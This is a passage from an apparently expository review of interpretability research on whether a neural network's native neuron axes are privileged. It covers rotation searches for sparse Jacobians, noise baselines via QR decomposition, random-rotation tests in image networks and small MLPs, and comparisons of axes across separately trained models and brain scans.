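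This would explain the decline with depth. The stream entering the first block consists mostly of embeddings. If that block's weights respond mainly to the directions that embeddings use most, rotating by $V$ gathers the large weights into a few columns and leaves the others small. Each block then adds its output to the stream, so the embedding's directions become less relevant with depth. A similar rotation derived from the output matrix might well show the opposite trend, with the sparsest weights near the end. Trying it would be an easy way to check whether the pattern comes from the layers or from the choice of rotation.

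The residual stream also forced CRG to use the same rotation for every layer. Baker's network has no residual stream, so each layer could use its own best rotation, and layers far from the input were not at a disadvantage.

They also measured different things. For Baker's last layer, which has no nonlinearity after it, the Jacobian is the weight matrix. For the other two layers, it is the weight matrix with each row multiplied by the slope of the nonlinearity at that unit. If the nonlinearity is ReLU, each row is either unchanged or all zeros, depending on the input. The weights can therefore be dense while half the entries of the Jacobian at a given image are zero.

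Finally, the inputs and outputs of Baker's network have fixed meanings, since the columns of $J_1$ correspond to pixels and the rows of $J_3$ to the ten digits. Training compares each of the ten outputs with a label, so rotating those axes would destroy their meaning. The pixels are a less complete explanation, because $R_1$ rotates the hidden units rather than the pixels, and the hidden units have an activation function in both the first and the middle layer. But if each first-layer unit responds to a small patch of the image, as Baker expected, then mixing units would replace small patches with larger ones, and the native axes would already be close to the sparsest. The middle layer has no pixels or labels on either side.

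The labels explain the last layer's behavior better than the architecture of hidden layers does. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) found that, in image classifiers, hidden units without an activation function were no less interpretable after rotation.

CRG also found that some of the singular vectors were easy to interpret. The top one was related to token frequency, and others in GPT-J separated religion from technology or positive from negative sentiment. In CLIP, the top ones were filters for colour and for coarse or fine patterns. This is some evidence that the stream has meaningful directions other than its native axes. However, singular vectors are only well defined when their singular values differ. If two values are equal, rotating the two vectors within their plane gives another valid decomposition. The top singular values of an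 embedding are usually well separated, but many of the lower ones nearly coincide, so the corresponding directions in $V$ are partly arbitrary.

### How many zeros a rotation can create in noise

Finding a sparser basis is evidence about a network only if the same search does worse on a matrix without structure. Neither CRG nor Baker reported such a comparison. For Baker's method, standard linear algebra gives part of the answer.

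The QR decomposition writes any square matrix as $J=QT$, where $Q$ is orthogonal and $T$ is upper triangular, so that everything below its diagonal is zero. Multiply by $Q^\top$ and the result is

$$Q^\top J=T$$

$Q^\top$ may include a reflection, but flipping the sign of one row turns it into a rotation without affecting the score. For example,

$$\frac15\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\-4&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\4&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5&2.2\\0&0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

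The score falls from −1.95 to −12.6, although the original matrix contains nothing worth discovering.

A rotation can set almost half of the entries to zero in any square Jacobian, including one filled with random numbers. In $n$ dimensions, rotating the space so that the first column lies along the first axis sets $n-1$ entries to zero. Rotating the remaining axes among themselves then sets $n-2$ entries in the second column to zero, and so on. This gives $n(n-1)/2$ zeros in total, which is also the number of independent angles in the rotation.

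The effect on Baker's score is large. A 100 by 100 matrix of standard normal noise scores about −19,700 on average. After the QR rotation it scores about −59,300, or three times as much, and an optimised rotation can only do better. (QR decomposition also came up in the thread, as a way to keep the search among rotations. Nobody there mentioned that it produces zeros by itself.)

The number of available zeros depends on the shape of the Jacobian. Suppose, for illustration, that both hidden layers have 100 units. MNIST images have 784 pixels, and there are ten digits:

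| Layer | Shape of the Jacobian | Zeros a rotation can create in noise | Share of all entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 100 × 784 | 4,950 | 6.3% |
| Middle | 100 × 100 | 4,950 | 49.5% |
| Last | 10 × 100 | 45 | 4.5% |

This is Baker's pattern. With these widths, a search on an untrained network should also change the middle layer drastically and the first and last layers only a little, because the first and last Jacobians have far more columns than rows. If ReLU switches off half of the hidden units, fewer new zeros are available, but the middle layer still has the largest share, at 12%, compared with 1.6% in the first layer and 4.5% in the last. The pattern would not hold if the first layer had nearly as many units as there are pixels.

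The direction of the search also affects which layer changes the most. A search that starts at the output and rotates the input side of the last layer can produce 945 zeros among that layer's 1,000 entries even if the entries are random noise, so the last layer should change the most. According to Baker's caption, the plotted Jacobian had its output rotated, which fits the forward search.

This doesn't prove that Baker's result was an artefact, because a trained middle layer may be sparser in its best basis than noise is. A commenter's estimate in the thread hints at this: in the rotated Jacobian, fewer than 20 neurons seemed to determine most of the output. The QR rotation of a noise matrix gives a triangular matrix in which every row has nonzero entries. If all but 20 rows are empty, the Jacobian has a rank of at most 20, and rotation can't lower a matrix's rank.

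If the commenter read the plot correctly, the middle layer passed its information through only 20 directions at that input. But low rank isn't evidence for a particular basis, because one can rotate those 20 directions among themselves in any way and the other rows stay empty.

The proper control is to run the same search on a network with random weights. Farnik and colleagues ran this control for their learned directions and could make the Jacobians of trained transformers much sparser than those of re-initialised ones, though the objection about scale still applies. The comparison is also worth making for other measures. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports in its title a case where metrics failed this test.

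### Where the search can get stuck

Baker took the identity matrix on the last layer as a hint that the method was finding something real. But if $B$ starts at zero, the first rotation is the identity, and the search can also return it because the shape of the score keeps the search from moving away.

The score has a sharp corner at zero. Moving an entry away from zero in either direction raises its contribution at a rate of 100, whereas for an entry of 1 the rate is only 0.83. Any existing zero therefore opposes rotations that would fill it, even if a much sparser basis exists further away. Consider

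$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

with one zero and a score of −14.5. A clockwise rotation by 45 degrees gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.71&1.41&1.41\\-0.71&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

with two zeros and a score of −23.8. To get there, the search has to pass through worse matrices. After 10 degrees the score is −8.4, and it doesn't fall below its starting value until the rotation exceeds 41 degrees. Gradient descent takes small steps downhill, so it stays at the identity.

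The Jacobian of a ReLU layer has many zeros because each inactive unit gives it a row of zeros. Mixing an active unit into that row fills it with nonzero entries. A search that starts at the identity might therefore leave the first layer unchanged because of the sparsity score, whether or not the layer's native axes mean anything.

This explains only part of the pattern. The middle layer has the same nonlinearity and should also have empty rows, yet it changed. Perhaps it started from a different rotation, or its gains were large enough to move the search away. The last layer has no nonlinearity after it, so its Jacobian should contain few exact zeros.

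There the identity is suspicious for a different reason. If the layer is dense and its entries are not tiny compared with 0.1, then by the QR argument some rotation must produce 45 zeros. In a 10 by 100 matrix of standard-size noise, this would improve the score from about −1,970 to about −2,330. So if the search returns the identity, either the native matrix already has many entries near zero or the search stopped too early. A search with a learning rate of 0.0001 can stop too early when the weights are large, because the score is almost flat there, with a slope of only 0.04 at an entry of 5.

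Commenters knew that gradient descent might not find the best rotation. One called this a random non-convex optimisation problem and doubted that a much better general method existed. Commenters also raised the possibility of solving a relaxed version of the problem, which would show how far a given rotation is from the optimum. A simpler check is to repeat the search from many random rotations. If the search returned to the identity for the last layer each time, apart from the order and signs of the axes, the starting point could not explain that result.

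### Two tests from the thread

The post defines the goal as sparsity on average over all the training inputs. Baker was reluctant to optimise that average directly because of the computation required, and wondered whether a rotation fitted to one or a few inputs would also work for the rest. A commenter asked whether the plotted Jacobian came from a single data point and suggested looking for one rotation that works for many points at once. Baker replied that looking for such a rotation was already the plan.

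Using many inputs would remove most of the zeros that a rotation can guarantee. A rotation of 100 units has 4,950 angles, however many inputs are used. For a thousand unrelated 100 by 100 Jacobians, it can guarantee only about 4,950 zeros among ten million entries. Using many inputs doesn't help with Baker's last layer, which is linear and so has the same Jacobian at every input.

But averaging introduces a bias towards the native axes. In a ReLU layer, each input leaves some units inactive, and their rows are empty only in native coordinates. Suppose the weights are standard normal noise and half of the units are inactive at each input. The average score per entry is then about −6.0 in the native basis and about −2.4 after a random rotation. A search over many inputs would therefore be strongly biased towards staying near the native basis, even in an untrained network. This shows that the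 architecture privileges those axes, but not that training has aligned anything with them, so one would again have to compare the trained network with a random one.

The second proposal was to test whether neighbouring layers give the same basis. For three successive sets of activations, $X\to Y\to Z$, researchers would find the rotation of $Y$ that makes its dependence on $X$ sparsest, and separately the rotation of $Y$ that makes $Z$'s dependence on it sparsest. They would then check whether the two rotations pick out the same directions. Another commenter reasoned that the two should mostly match if the rotated basis matters to how the network works and doesn't just make a picture easier to look at.

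This is a better test than sparsity alone. In noise, both searches would succeed, but the directions they found would be unrelated. With 100 units, a direction from the first search would typically have a cosine of about 0.3 with its closest match from the second, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The test's one weakness is that if both searches start at the identity and get stuck there, they agree perfectly only because they started in the same place.

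Baker was slightly sceptical that the rotations would match, but counted the identity matrix on the last layer as some evidence that they would, because the sparsest output directions there coincided with the labels, which are known to be meaningful. This is weak evidence, since a search can return the identity for other reasons. Baker described the method as the most obvious thing to try, not as an attempt to derive a principled basis.

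Later work on compressing language models points against an exact match, at least in the residual stream. *RoShift* (2026) fits a separate rotation $Q_l$ to each layer, so that the layer can ignore more of its input. Since neighbouring rotations differ, it needs a transition matrix between them:

$$T_l=Q_l^\top Q_{l+1}$$

If both layers preferred the same directions in the same order, $T_l$ would be the identity and unnecessary. But *RoShift* chooses its rotations to limit the error from discarding small activations, and it compares what two layers read from the stream. The thread's test would need a separate experiment, because it compares what one layer writes with what the next one reads.

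A sceptical commenter suggested judging the rotations instead by whether the rotated network trains better. Baker didn't expect it to, reasoning that there is probably a reason training doesn't arrive at the interpretable basis. For Baker, the real test was whether the rotations helped in understanding what the MNIST network does.

### The objection from superposition

The most fundamental objection in the thread was that there might be no basis to find. If a network stores more features than it has dimensions, no rotation can give each feature its own axis. For example, *Toy Models of Superposition* describes five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions. Their coordinates form a matrix with two rows and five columns. Rotating the pentagon so that one feature lies along an axis produces one zero among the ten entries, and no other angle produces more. The search would return a slightly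 sparser matrix, but the features would overlap as much as before.

Baker replied that networks whose training error has reached zero are mostly not in superposition. They tend to lie in broad basins, regions where the weights can change a lot without increasing the error. Baker inferred that these networks have few independent features and so little need to pack them together. Networks outside such basins might be in superposition, and where the method found a good basis, it might even separate the overlapping features.

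The commenter disagreed, making the familiar argument that giving each rare feature its own neuron is wasteful because rare features seldom occur together. Two independent features that are each present in 5% of the data occur together in only 0.25% of it. The comment says 0.025%, but the error doesn't affect the argument. Baker conceded the point but maintained that networks could still be made sparser.

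Another exchange showed how little a rotation can do here. One participant suggested that if a single number rises for both dog heads and car fronts, then the network treats them as the same thing. A second replied with a counterexample. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two ordinary-sized numbers of which exactly one is nonzero at a time, and store them in a single number $Z$:

$$Z=\begin{cases}X+\mu&\text{if } X \text{ is present}\\ Y-\mu&\text{if } Y \text{ is present}\end{cases}$$

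If $\mu$ is very large, the sign of $Z$ almost always shows which of the two features is present, and subtracting or adding $\mu$ recovers its value. The network can therefore distinguish the features even though they share one axis. In one dimension, the only change of axis that preserves lengths is a flip of sign, so no rotation can separate them. The commenter offered this as an illustration of what is possible and didn't claim that real networks store features this way.

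The objection applies to every invertible change of basis, because none of them changes the number of axes. The commenter who raised it proposed instead an expanded view of the network with one neuron for each feature, but worried that this view might be exponentially large, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Baker's method depends on exchanging axes one for one, which the expanded view does not do.

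## Random rotations tested on single networks

Random rotations provide the baseline that Baker's and CRG's experiments lacked. A researcher scores some property of a layer in the native basis, then scores it again after randomly rotating the activations, usually for many rotations. The next layer can undo each rotation, so no information is lost. If the score falls for almost every rotation, the property depends on the native axes. If it stays the same, the native axes are no better for this purpose than any others.

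Optimising a rotation tests whether some other basis scores higher than the native one, but the search fits thousands of angles to the data and can find sparse coordinates even in noise. A random rotation isn't fitted to anything, so it can't produce structure in this way, though it is almost useless for finding a better basis. Suppose an ideal basis would give each of 256 features its own axis, and the native basis mixes these features in pairs. Each native unit then responds to two features, while a randomly rotated unit responds slightly to all 256. The native basis would beat any random rotation one could realistically draw, although rotating each pair by 45 degrees would give a better one. A lower score under random rotation therefore shows that the native axes are better than typical axes, but a better basis may still exist.

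The cause of the fall depends on where in the network it occurs. In the residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm, a fall would have to come from training or initialisation. In a hidden layer with an activation function, the architecture alone might cause it, so researchers again need an untrained network for comparison. The experiments below all concern hidden activations next to an activation function, and none rotates the parameter vector.

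### Concept detectors in an image network

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, ran this test on AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that they had trained to recognise places such as kitchens and coasts. They wanted to know why single units often respond to something recognisable, such as table lamps. Training might line up meaningful properties with units, or most directions in activation space might respond to something recognisable, whether or not they are units. Szegedy and colleagues had supported the second explanation in 2013, when they reported that single units were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units.

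They studied the fifth convolutional layer, which has 256 units. Each unit produces a map of how strongly it responds at each position in an image. To label the units automatically, they used a collection of images in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes:

1. For each unit, keep only the positions where its activation is in the top 0.5% for the whole dataset.
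2. Compare these regions with the marked regions for each concept, dividing the area of their overlap by the area that they cover together.
3. If the result exceeds 0.04 for some concept, count the unit as a detector of its best-matching concept.
4. Count how many different concepts have at least one detector.

A threshold of 0.04 is lenient, but Bau and colleagues found that changing it did not affect the ranking of networks. They also asked people to check the labels of units in this layer that people could interpret. These raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by other people.

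The researchers drew a random rotation $Q$ by filling a 256 by 256 matrix with normally distributed random numbers and making its columns perpendicular. Each rotated unit is a weighted sum of all the original units, with typical weights of about 0.06. After the rotation, the number of different concepts detected by at least one unit fell by 80%.

They also tried partial rotations $Q^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A rotation in 256 dimensions turns 128 separate planes, each by its own angle, and $Q^\alpha$ multiplies each angle by $\alpha$. The number of concepts decreased as the rotation grew, which is consistent with the native basis being a local maximum. A better basis could still exist nearby, because a rotation of 256 units has 32,640 independent angles, and a randomly chosen path through so many dimensions would almost certainly miss it.

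*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on objects. Interpretability fell in both, but it fell further in the network trained on places, which had more detectors before rotation.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether later layers could use the rotated activations. They froze the lower layers of a network, then reset and retrained the upper ones. Accuracy was 51.9% with the native activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. The native axes therefore made almost no difference to learning the task from the frozen layers, although they did matter for labelling units.

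For some concepts, such as heads, the images that activated a rotated unit most strongly looked as consistent as those for a native unit. Only the score over the whole dataset showed that the rotated unit was a worse detector. This may be why Szegedy and colleagues, who judged directions by their top images, saw no difference.

ReLU alone is unlikely to explain the 80% fall. Object and part detectors appeared only after about 10,000 training steps, so much of what the rotation destroyed was learned during training. But the size of the fall is partly due to the scoring method, which counts different concepts, so the count also falls if several rotated units match the same one. Concepts that no rotated unit detects may still be present as combinations of units.

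A network's accuracy doesn't reliably indicate how interpretable its units are. Bau and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, made units much less interpretable, although accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% against 50.0%). They guessed that it lets a network rotate its axes more easily. But batch normalisation usually rescales each unit separately, which singles out the native axes much as ReLU does, so this guess would need to be tested.

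### Jacobian minors in small networks

A unit can be interpretable without playing any special part in how a layer transforms its inputs. Freedman and Mulligan (2025) studied the transformation directly in *Spontaneous Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Shallow MLPs*. They started from a theorem, proved by Kolmogorov and Arnold in the 1950s, that any continuous function of several variables can be built from addition and functions of one variable. In the proof's construction, a first layer maps $n$ inputs to at least $2n+1$ hidden units. At almost every input, most of these units are locally constant, so their rows in the layer's Jacobian are zero. Which rows are zero varies with the input. Freedman and Mulligan tested whether ordinary training produces a similar pattern.

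Their measurements use minors. A minor of size $k$ is the determinant of the entries where $k$ chosen rows and $k$ chosen columns of a matrix cross. In a layer's Jacobian, the rows are hidden units and the columns are inputs, so a minor of size 1 is the response of one unit to one input. *A Class of Rényi-based Concentration Metrics for Kolmogorov–Arnold Geometry in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Fernández, Jiménez-Cordero and Paris, 2026) describes larger minors geometrically. A minor of size 2 is the factor by which the area of a tiny square spanned by two inputs changes when the square is mapped into the hidden space and projected onto the plane of two hidden units.

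Here is a layer with two inputs and three hidden units, before and after a 45-degree rotation of the last two units:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\longrightarrow\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.71\\0&0.71\end{pmatrix}$$

The three minors of size 2 are 1, 0 and 0 before the rotation, and 0.71, 0.71 and 0 after it. Their squares add up to 1 in both cases. Rotations preserve the sum of squares for minors of any given size, so they can only redistribute it among those minors. If the largest minor shrinks under most rotations, the native axes concentrate the response in unusually few groups of units.

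The random rotation ratio measures this. At each input $x$, Freedman and Mulligan divided the largest minor of the Jacobian, ignoring signs, by the average of the largest minors after 400 random rotations of the hidden units:

$$r_k(x)=\frac{\max\,\lvert\text{size-}k\text{ minors of }J(x)\rvert}{\text{average over }R\text{ of }\max\,\lvert\text{size-}k\text{ minors of }RJ(x)\rvert}$$

They then averaged the ratio over all inputs. For a perfectly aligned Jacobian with three inputs and seven hidden units, the average was 1.48, 1.80 and 2.61 for minors of size 1, 2 and 3. For two Jacobians filled with random numbers, the average ranged from 0.77 to 0.99.

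Unlike these random matrices, untrained networks had ratios roughly equal to $k$, so about 3 for minors of size 3. The likely cause is their activation function, GELU, a smooth version of ReLU that nearly switches off about half of the units at any input. As with Baker's sparsity score, this favours the native axes before any training, because a random rotation shrinks typical entries by a factor of $\sqrt2$ and typical minors of size 3 by about 2.8. So only a change from the untrained value is evidence about training.

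Freedman and Mulligan made this comparison for networks with three inputs, one hidden layer of 4 to 32 units and one output. They trained the networks on three tasks. In the "xor" task, the target was the product $\sin(\pi x_1)\sin(\pi x_2)\sin(\pi x_3)$, a continuous version of the logical function. In the linear task, the target was a weighted sum of the inputs, and in the random task, the targets were arbitrary numbers.

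For minors of size 1, the ratios stayed near their untrained values on all three tasks. For sizes 2 and 3, they rose noticeably more on xor than on the other two. The rise began when the network explained about half of the variance in the targets, or slightly earlier.

A related measure, the participation ratio, measures how evenly the total absolute value is spread across the minors. It is the sum of their absolute values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. It equals 1 if only one minor is nonzero, and its maximum for minors of size 3 in a network with 32 hidden units is 70.4.

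| Network with 32 hidden units | Variance explained | Participation ratio, size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | – | 6.29 | 18.64 | 27.25 |
| Trained on linear | 100% | 6.31 | 18.64 | 26.62 |
| Trained on random | 2% | 5.67 | 15.42 | 20.97 |
| Trained on xor | 98.5% | 6.08 | 13.26 | 16.24 |

Training on XOR concentrated the response in fewer groups of units, while training on the linear task barely changed it. Fernández and colleagues point out that the maximum participation ratio grows with the number of hidden units, so the same value can mean high concentration in a wide network and low concentration in a narrow one. They propose measures that always range from 0 to 1.

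Freedman and Mulligan interpret a large rotation ratio as a sign that a particular group of inputs acts on a particular group of hidden units. The evidence is better for the hidden units than for the inputs, since they rotated only the hidden units. Minors of size 3 include all three inputs, so only minors of size 1 and 2 can single out specific inputs. Training changed little at size 1, but the xor networks did show an effect at size 2.

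They also trained networks on versions of xor with rotated input axes. The rotation ratios were about a tenth of those for the original task, but still above 1. Much of the original effect therefore depended on the task being aligned with the input axes, and real tasks may not be.

The contrast between tasks depends on batch size, the number of examples the optimiser uses per step. With 250 examples per step, the pattern was almost absent on the random task. With all 1,000, it was nearly indistinguishable from the pattern on xor, although a single hidden layer still couldn't fit the random task's targets.

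These results are about activations, not single weights. If small weights had caused the near-zero rows of the Jacobian, the same rows would have been near zero at every input. At the main batch size, almost no rows were near zero at every input, so the near-zero rows came from the slopes of the activation function, which change with the input.

In *Scale-Agnostic Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Neural Networks* (2025), Vanherreweghe, Freedman and Adams trained networks on the handwritten digits that Baker had used. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 to 256 units, and they trained each size five times. The rotation ratio again rose above its untrained value, and signs of alignment were stronger in the first layer than the second. This fits Baker's observation that a search for sparsity changed the middle layer much more than the first, because a layer that is already well aligned has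 less room to improve. But Vanherreweghe and colleagues measured how both layers respond to pixels, whereas Baker measured how the middle layer responds to the layer before it. The ratio also varied a lot between runs because it depends on the largest of a random sample of minors. They recommend it only as secondary confirmation.

### Moving the axes of the activation function

In all these networks, the activation function acts on the stored units, so a rotation moves away from both at once. George Bird separated them in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* by giving the activation function axes of its own. For perpendicular unit vectors $b_1,\dots,b_n$, one can define

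$$\sigma(x)=\sum_i\tanh(x\cdot b_i)\,b_i$$

This is the same as rotating the activations, applying tanh to each coordinate, and rotating back. The network still stores one number per unit, but tanh no longer acts on those units separately. If tanh causes activations to align with the stored units, they should now align with the vectors $b_i$ instead, but if something else causes the alignment, they should still align with the stored units.

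The method detects alignment by rotating a cone through a full circle in the plane of two chosen axes and counting the activation vectors inside it at each angle. In the main experiments, the cone extended about 26 degrees to each side of its centre. The count peaks at each axis if activations cluster around the axes, and stays flat if they have no preferred direction.

Bird applied this to small autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it. There were no class labels that could favour particular axes, and neither the optimiser nor the initial weights favoured any. In the main experiment, Bird recorded the activations before they passed through tanh. The counts were very low before training and peaked at the axes of tanh afterwards. In a control with ten hidden units, random axes gave no signal, and the axes of the stored units gave only a small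 peak that didn't follow the expected pattern.

This is good evidence that the activation function can cause alignment, but moving the axes adds less than it seems to. Let $R$ be the rotation whose rows are the vectors $b_i$. The new network computes

$$W_2R^\top\tanh(RW_1x)$$

which is an ordinary tanh network with weights $RW_1$ and $W_2R^\top$. Gradient descent with momentum treats the two versions alike, and so does the random initialisation. If activations align with the units of an ordinary network trained this way, they therefore have to follow the axes when these move. The control confirms that nothing else in the setup favours the stored units. The argument does not carry over to optimisers such as Adam, which adjust each weight separately.

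Alignment also doesn't guarantee that an axis distinguishes one input from another. In a network with 24 hidden units, some peaks contained around 90% of the test images. A direction drawn uniformly at random would fall into such a cone less than once in a billion times, so the clustering is very strong. But if 90% of images point in nearly the same direction, knowing that an image points that way reveals little about what it shows.

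Sets of axes that aren't perpendicular gave less regular results. Bird tried $n+1$ evenly spaced directions in $n$ dimensions. In small autoencoders, the activations clustered between these directions, and in larger ones, they clustered around them. With many more directions than dimensions, both patterns occurred. Using the gaps between axes may increase capacity, since ten perpendicular axes provide only 20 directions along them, counting both signs, but 1,024 directions equally close to all ten. The activation function influences how activations are arranged, but a score that measures only activity along single axes would miss some of its effects.

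Some networks showed a signal only when Bird widened the cone, in one case to 53 degrees on each side. At that width, the untrained network also had four regular peaks, which may come from the geometry of the measurement or from an earlier activation function that confines activations to a box.

Bird also tested whether the aligned directions were interpretable. In an autoencoder for small colour photographs, one axis had negative values for ships and aeroplanes and positive values for frogs, horses and deer, which suggests that it separated sky and water from woodland. Random axes showed no such pattern. However, Bird picked the examples by hand, and some of the network's other axes did not distinguish between categories.

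## Comparisons of the axes of separately trained networks

To test whether separate training runs arrive at the same axes, researchers train two networks from different random starting weights (different seeds) and compare their activations on the same inputs. Rotating a single network can't test this, because it only shows whether that network's own axes are special. If the axes are arbitrary, the two networks should have similar geometry, meaning which inputs produce similar activations, but their units should match no better than randomly rotated ones. If training reproduces the axes, each unit in one network should have a counterpart in the other, though probably in a different position.

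Suppose network A has one unit that responds to plural nouns and another that responds to negative words, and the two responses are uncorrelated and equally variable. If network B has the same two units in the opposite order, each unit has a counterpart with a correlation of 1. If B's axes are instead rotated by 45 degrees, each of its units responds to both properties, and the best correlation is 0.71. The distances between inputs are the same in both cases, so comparing them would not reveal this difference.

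*Soft Matching Distance* expresses the two kinds of agreement in nearly identical formulas. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of the two networks, with one row per input and one column per unit:

$$\min_{Q\ \text{orthogonal}}\lVert X-YQ\rVert\qquad\qquad\min_{P\ \text{reordering}}\lVert X-YP\rVert$$

The search over $Q$, called orthogonal Procrustes, measures agreement on geometry, and the search over $P$ measures agreement on axes. A reordering matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, is also orthogonal. A $Q$ far from the identity may therefore be just a reordering, so it doesn't show that the axes disagree.

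### Image networks from different seeds

Brown and colleagues ran two experiments in 2023 whose results seem to conflict. In one, they took a convolutional network that classified small photographs with 92% accuracy and applied a random rotation to its first layer, just before the nonlinearity. They froze that layer and retrained all the later ones, then did the same with each later layer in turn. Even after retraining, the error rose about as much as if they had replaced the rotated layers with untrained ones.

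Zhou and colleagues found that a network could learn equally well from rotated activations, but they rotated after the nonlinearity, where the next layer can reverse the rotation. Brown and colleagues rotated before it, which changes what the nonlinearity discards. If the starting weights are normally distributed, rotating an untrained layer gives another equally likely untrained layer, so rotation removes no advantage. Rotating a trained layer removes nearly all its advantage, so what the layer has learned must depend on the axes along which the nonlinearity acts.

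Rotation did more damage in later layers, even when Brown and colleagues rotated only one layer at a time. They point to earlier work in which random features could replace the early layers of an image network with little loss of performance, so a rotation has less to destroy there.

Their other experiment compared separately trained networks. They matched units one to one so that the total covariance between partners was as large as possible:

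$$\max_{p}\sum_i \mathrm{Cov}\bigl(X^{1}_i,\,X^{2}_{p(i)}\bigr)$$

Here $p$ is a reordering of the units, and $X^1$ and $X^2$ are the activations of the two networks. In theory, infinitely wide networks should match perfectly, because randomness in the starting weights averages out. But when Brown and colleagues widened a network up to 32-fold, the match hardly changed and stayed far from perfect. At all but the narrowest widths, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones.

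This contradicted the impression given by research on the whole parameter vector. Other researchers had reordered the units of one network to match another's, then moved in a straight line between the two parameter vectors. In wide networks the error barely rose along this line, which suggested that both networks had learned the same units. Brown and colleagues found that even without reordering, the error rises less in wide networks than in narrow ones. Averaging a trained network with random weights also does less harm when the network is wide. Wide networks tolerate noise in their weights, so low error along the line is poor evidence that their axes agree.

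Brown and colleagues concluded that a network needs a suitable basis, but that many different bases are suitable. Their comparison between networks does not show that the axes are arbitrary, because they did not check whether the match gets worse when one network is rotated. Comparing trained with untrained networks can't replace that check, because the units of an untrained network may respond mostly to broad properties such as brightness, which would make many of them similar and easy to match.

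*Soft Matching Distance* adds the missing control by rotating one of the two networks being compared. Image networks trained from different seeds matched best in the native basis, and the match gradually worsened with rotation in both early and late layers. The same happened between networks with different architectures and between networks trained on different sets of images. Part of this may come from ReLU, whose outputs are never negative. Units that tend to rise together match easily, and a rotation makes some of them fall when the others rise. Running the test on untrained networks would show how much of the effect comes from ReLU.

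Sharing the early layers brings the axes of two networks much closer. Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied its first few blocks into a second, froze them, and trained the rest of the second from a new random start. Freezing just two blocks clearly improved the match in the later ones, in both a convolutional network and an image transformer. It also reduced the accuracy lost when they attached the later layers of one network to the early layers of the other. To test their suspicion that the residual stream was carrying the axes forward, they removed the nonlinearities that acted on the stream in another network. This made little difference, so a purely linear stream doesn't cause the effect. The axes of the later layers seem to depend partly on chance differences in the early ones.

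### Twelve language models

De Varda and colleagues made the comparison in the residual stream, where no activation function picks out the units. They used 12 language models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Three were Mamba models, which process text without attention. The procedure for a pair of models was:

1. Give both models the same 627 sentences, and average each unit's activation over the tokens of each sentence. Leave out the first token, whose activations are often enormous.
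2. On 60% of the sentences, pair each unit of the target model with the unit of the source model that correlates with it most strongly, ignoring the sign.
3. Compute the correlation for each pair on another 20% of the sentences, and average over the target units.
4. Repeat with ten random rotations of the source model.

The scores come from sentences not used for the pairing, so chance matches don't inflate them. Several target units may share a partner, which would favour wide source models. This doesn't favour either the original or the rotated model, because they have the same width.

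Pythia-160M was compared with each of the other 11 models and with a copy of itself trained from another seed. The average correlation was 0.27 in the native basis and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027) and was positive for all 12 pairs. All the pairs include Pythia-160M, so they are less independent than the interval implies.

The effect is consistent but weak, since more than 90% of the score remains after a rotation. Much of the agreement between these models therefore comes from geometry that rotation preserves. The two Pythia seeds matched better than any other pair, at 0.30, but rotation reduced their score by about as much as it did for the others. Sharing an architecture made the models more similar but did not make their axes noticeably more privileged.

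De Varda and colleagues then replaced the target model with brain scans of people reading the same sentences. For each voxel (a small block of brain tissue) in regions that respond to language, they looked for the model unit that best predicted its activity. Rotation reduced the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment (about 17%) and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other (about 27%). The correlation fell for all 12 models in both experiments. The correlations are low partly because the scans are noisy. Even the selected voxels correlated with themselves at only 0.089 and 0.131 between sessions. The second result is also sensitive to the method. When the matching accounted for the sign of correlations, the native basis had only a marginal advantage. The researchers attribute this to an unusual model, GPT-2 XL.

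### Linguistic content and sparse readouts

De Varda and colleagues tested for content as well as convergence by using linguistic features as targets. Some were labels for whether a sentence or an invented word form was correct, and others were people's ratings of words.

| Feature | Average advantage of the native basis | Models with an advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inflection of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
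| Grammatical correctness, 12 constructions | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Category membership ("caterpillars, and other insects") | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Ratings for six senses, such as sight and touch | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Ratings for pleasantness, arousal and control | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

Among the grammatical constructions, the advantage seemed larger for agreement and irregular word forms than for purely structural rules. This advantage means that the best native unit tracks the feature slightly better than the best rotated one, which doesn't by itself make the unit readable.

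They also measured how many units it takes to read out a feature. They fitted a regression that predicts the feature from all the units in a layer, then computed the kurtosis of the regression weights, which is high if a few weights are much larger than the rest. In their version of kurtosis, normally distributed weights score 0, and a regression on 768 units with all its weight on one unit would score about 760. In every model, the weights were more concentrated in the native basis than in random rotations of it, for both the labels and the ratings.

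De Varda and colleagues describe this as the model reading each feature from a small subset of its units. But the result concerns activations, and the weights come from the researchers' regression rather than from the network. The network's later layers may read the feature differently.

### Distance from the best rotation

De Varda and colleagues searched for the rotation that maximises the matching score, starting from the native basis and using the same matrix exponential as Baker. The rotation they found scored higher than the native basis on held-out data for every model and every target. The gap was large when the target was another model or linguistic features, and smaller when it was brain scans. Such a search can stop at a local optimum, so the best possible score may be higher still.

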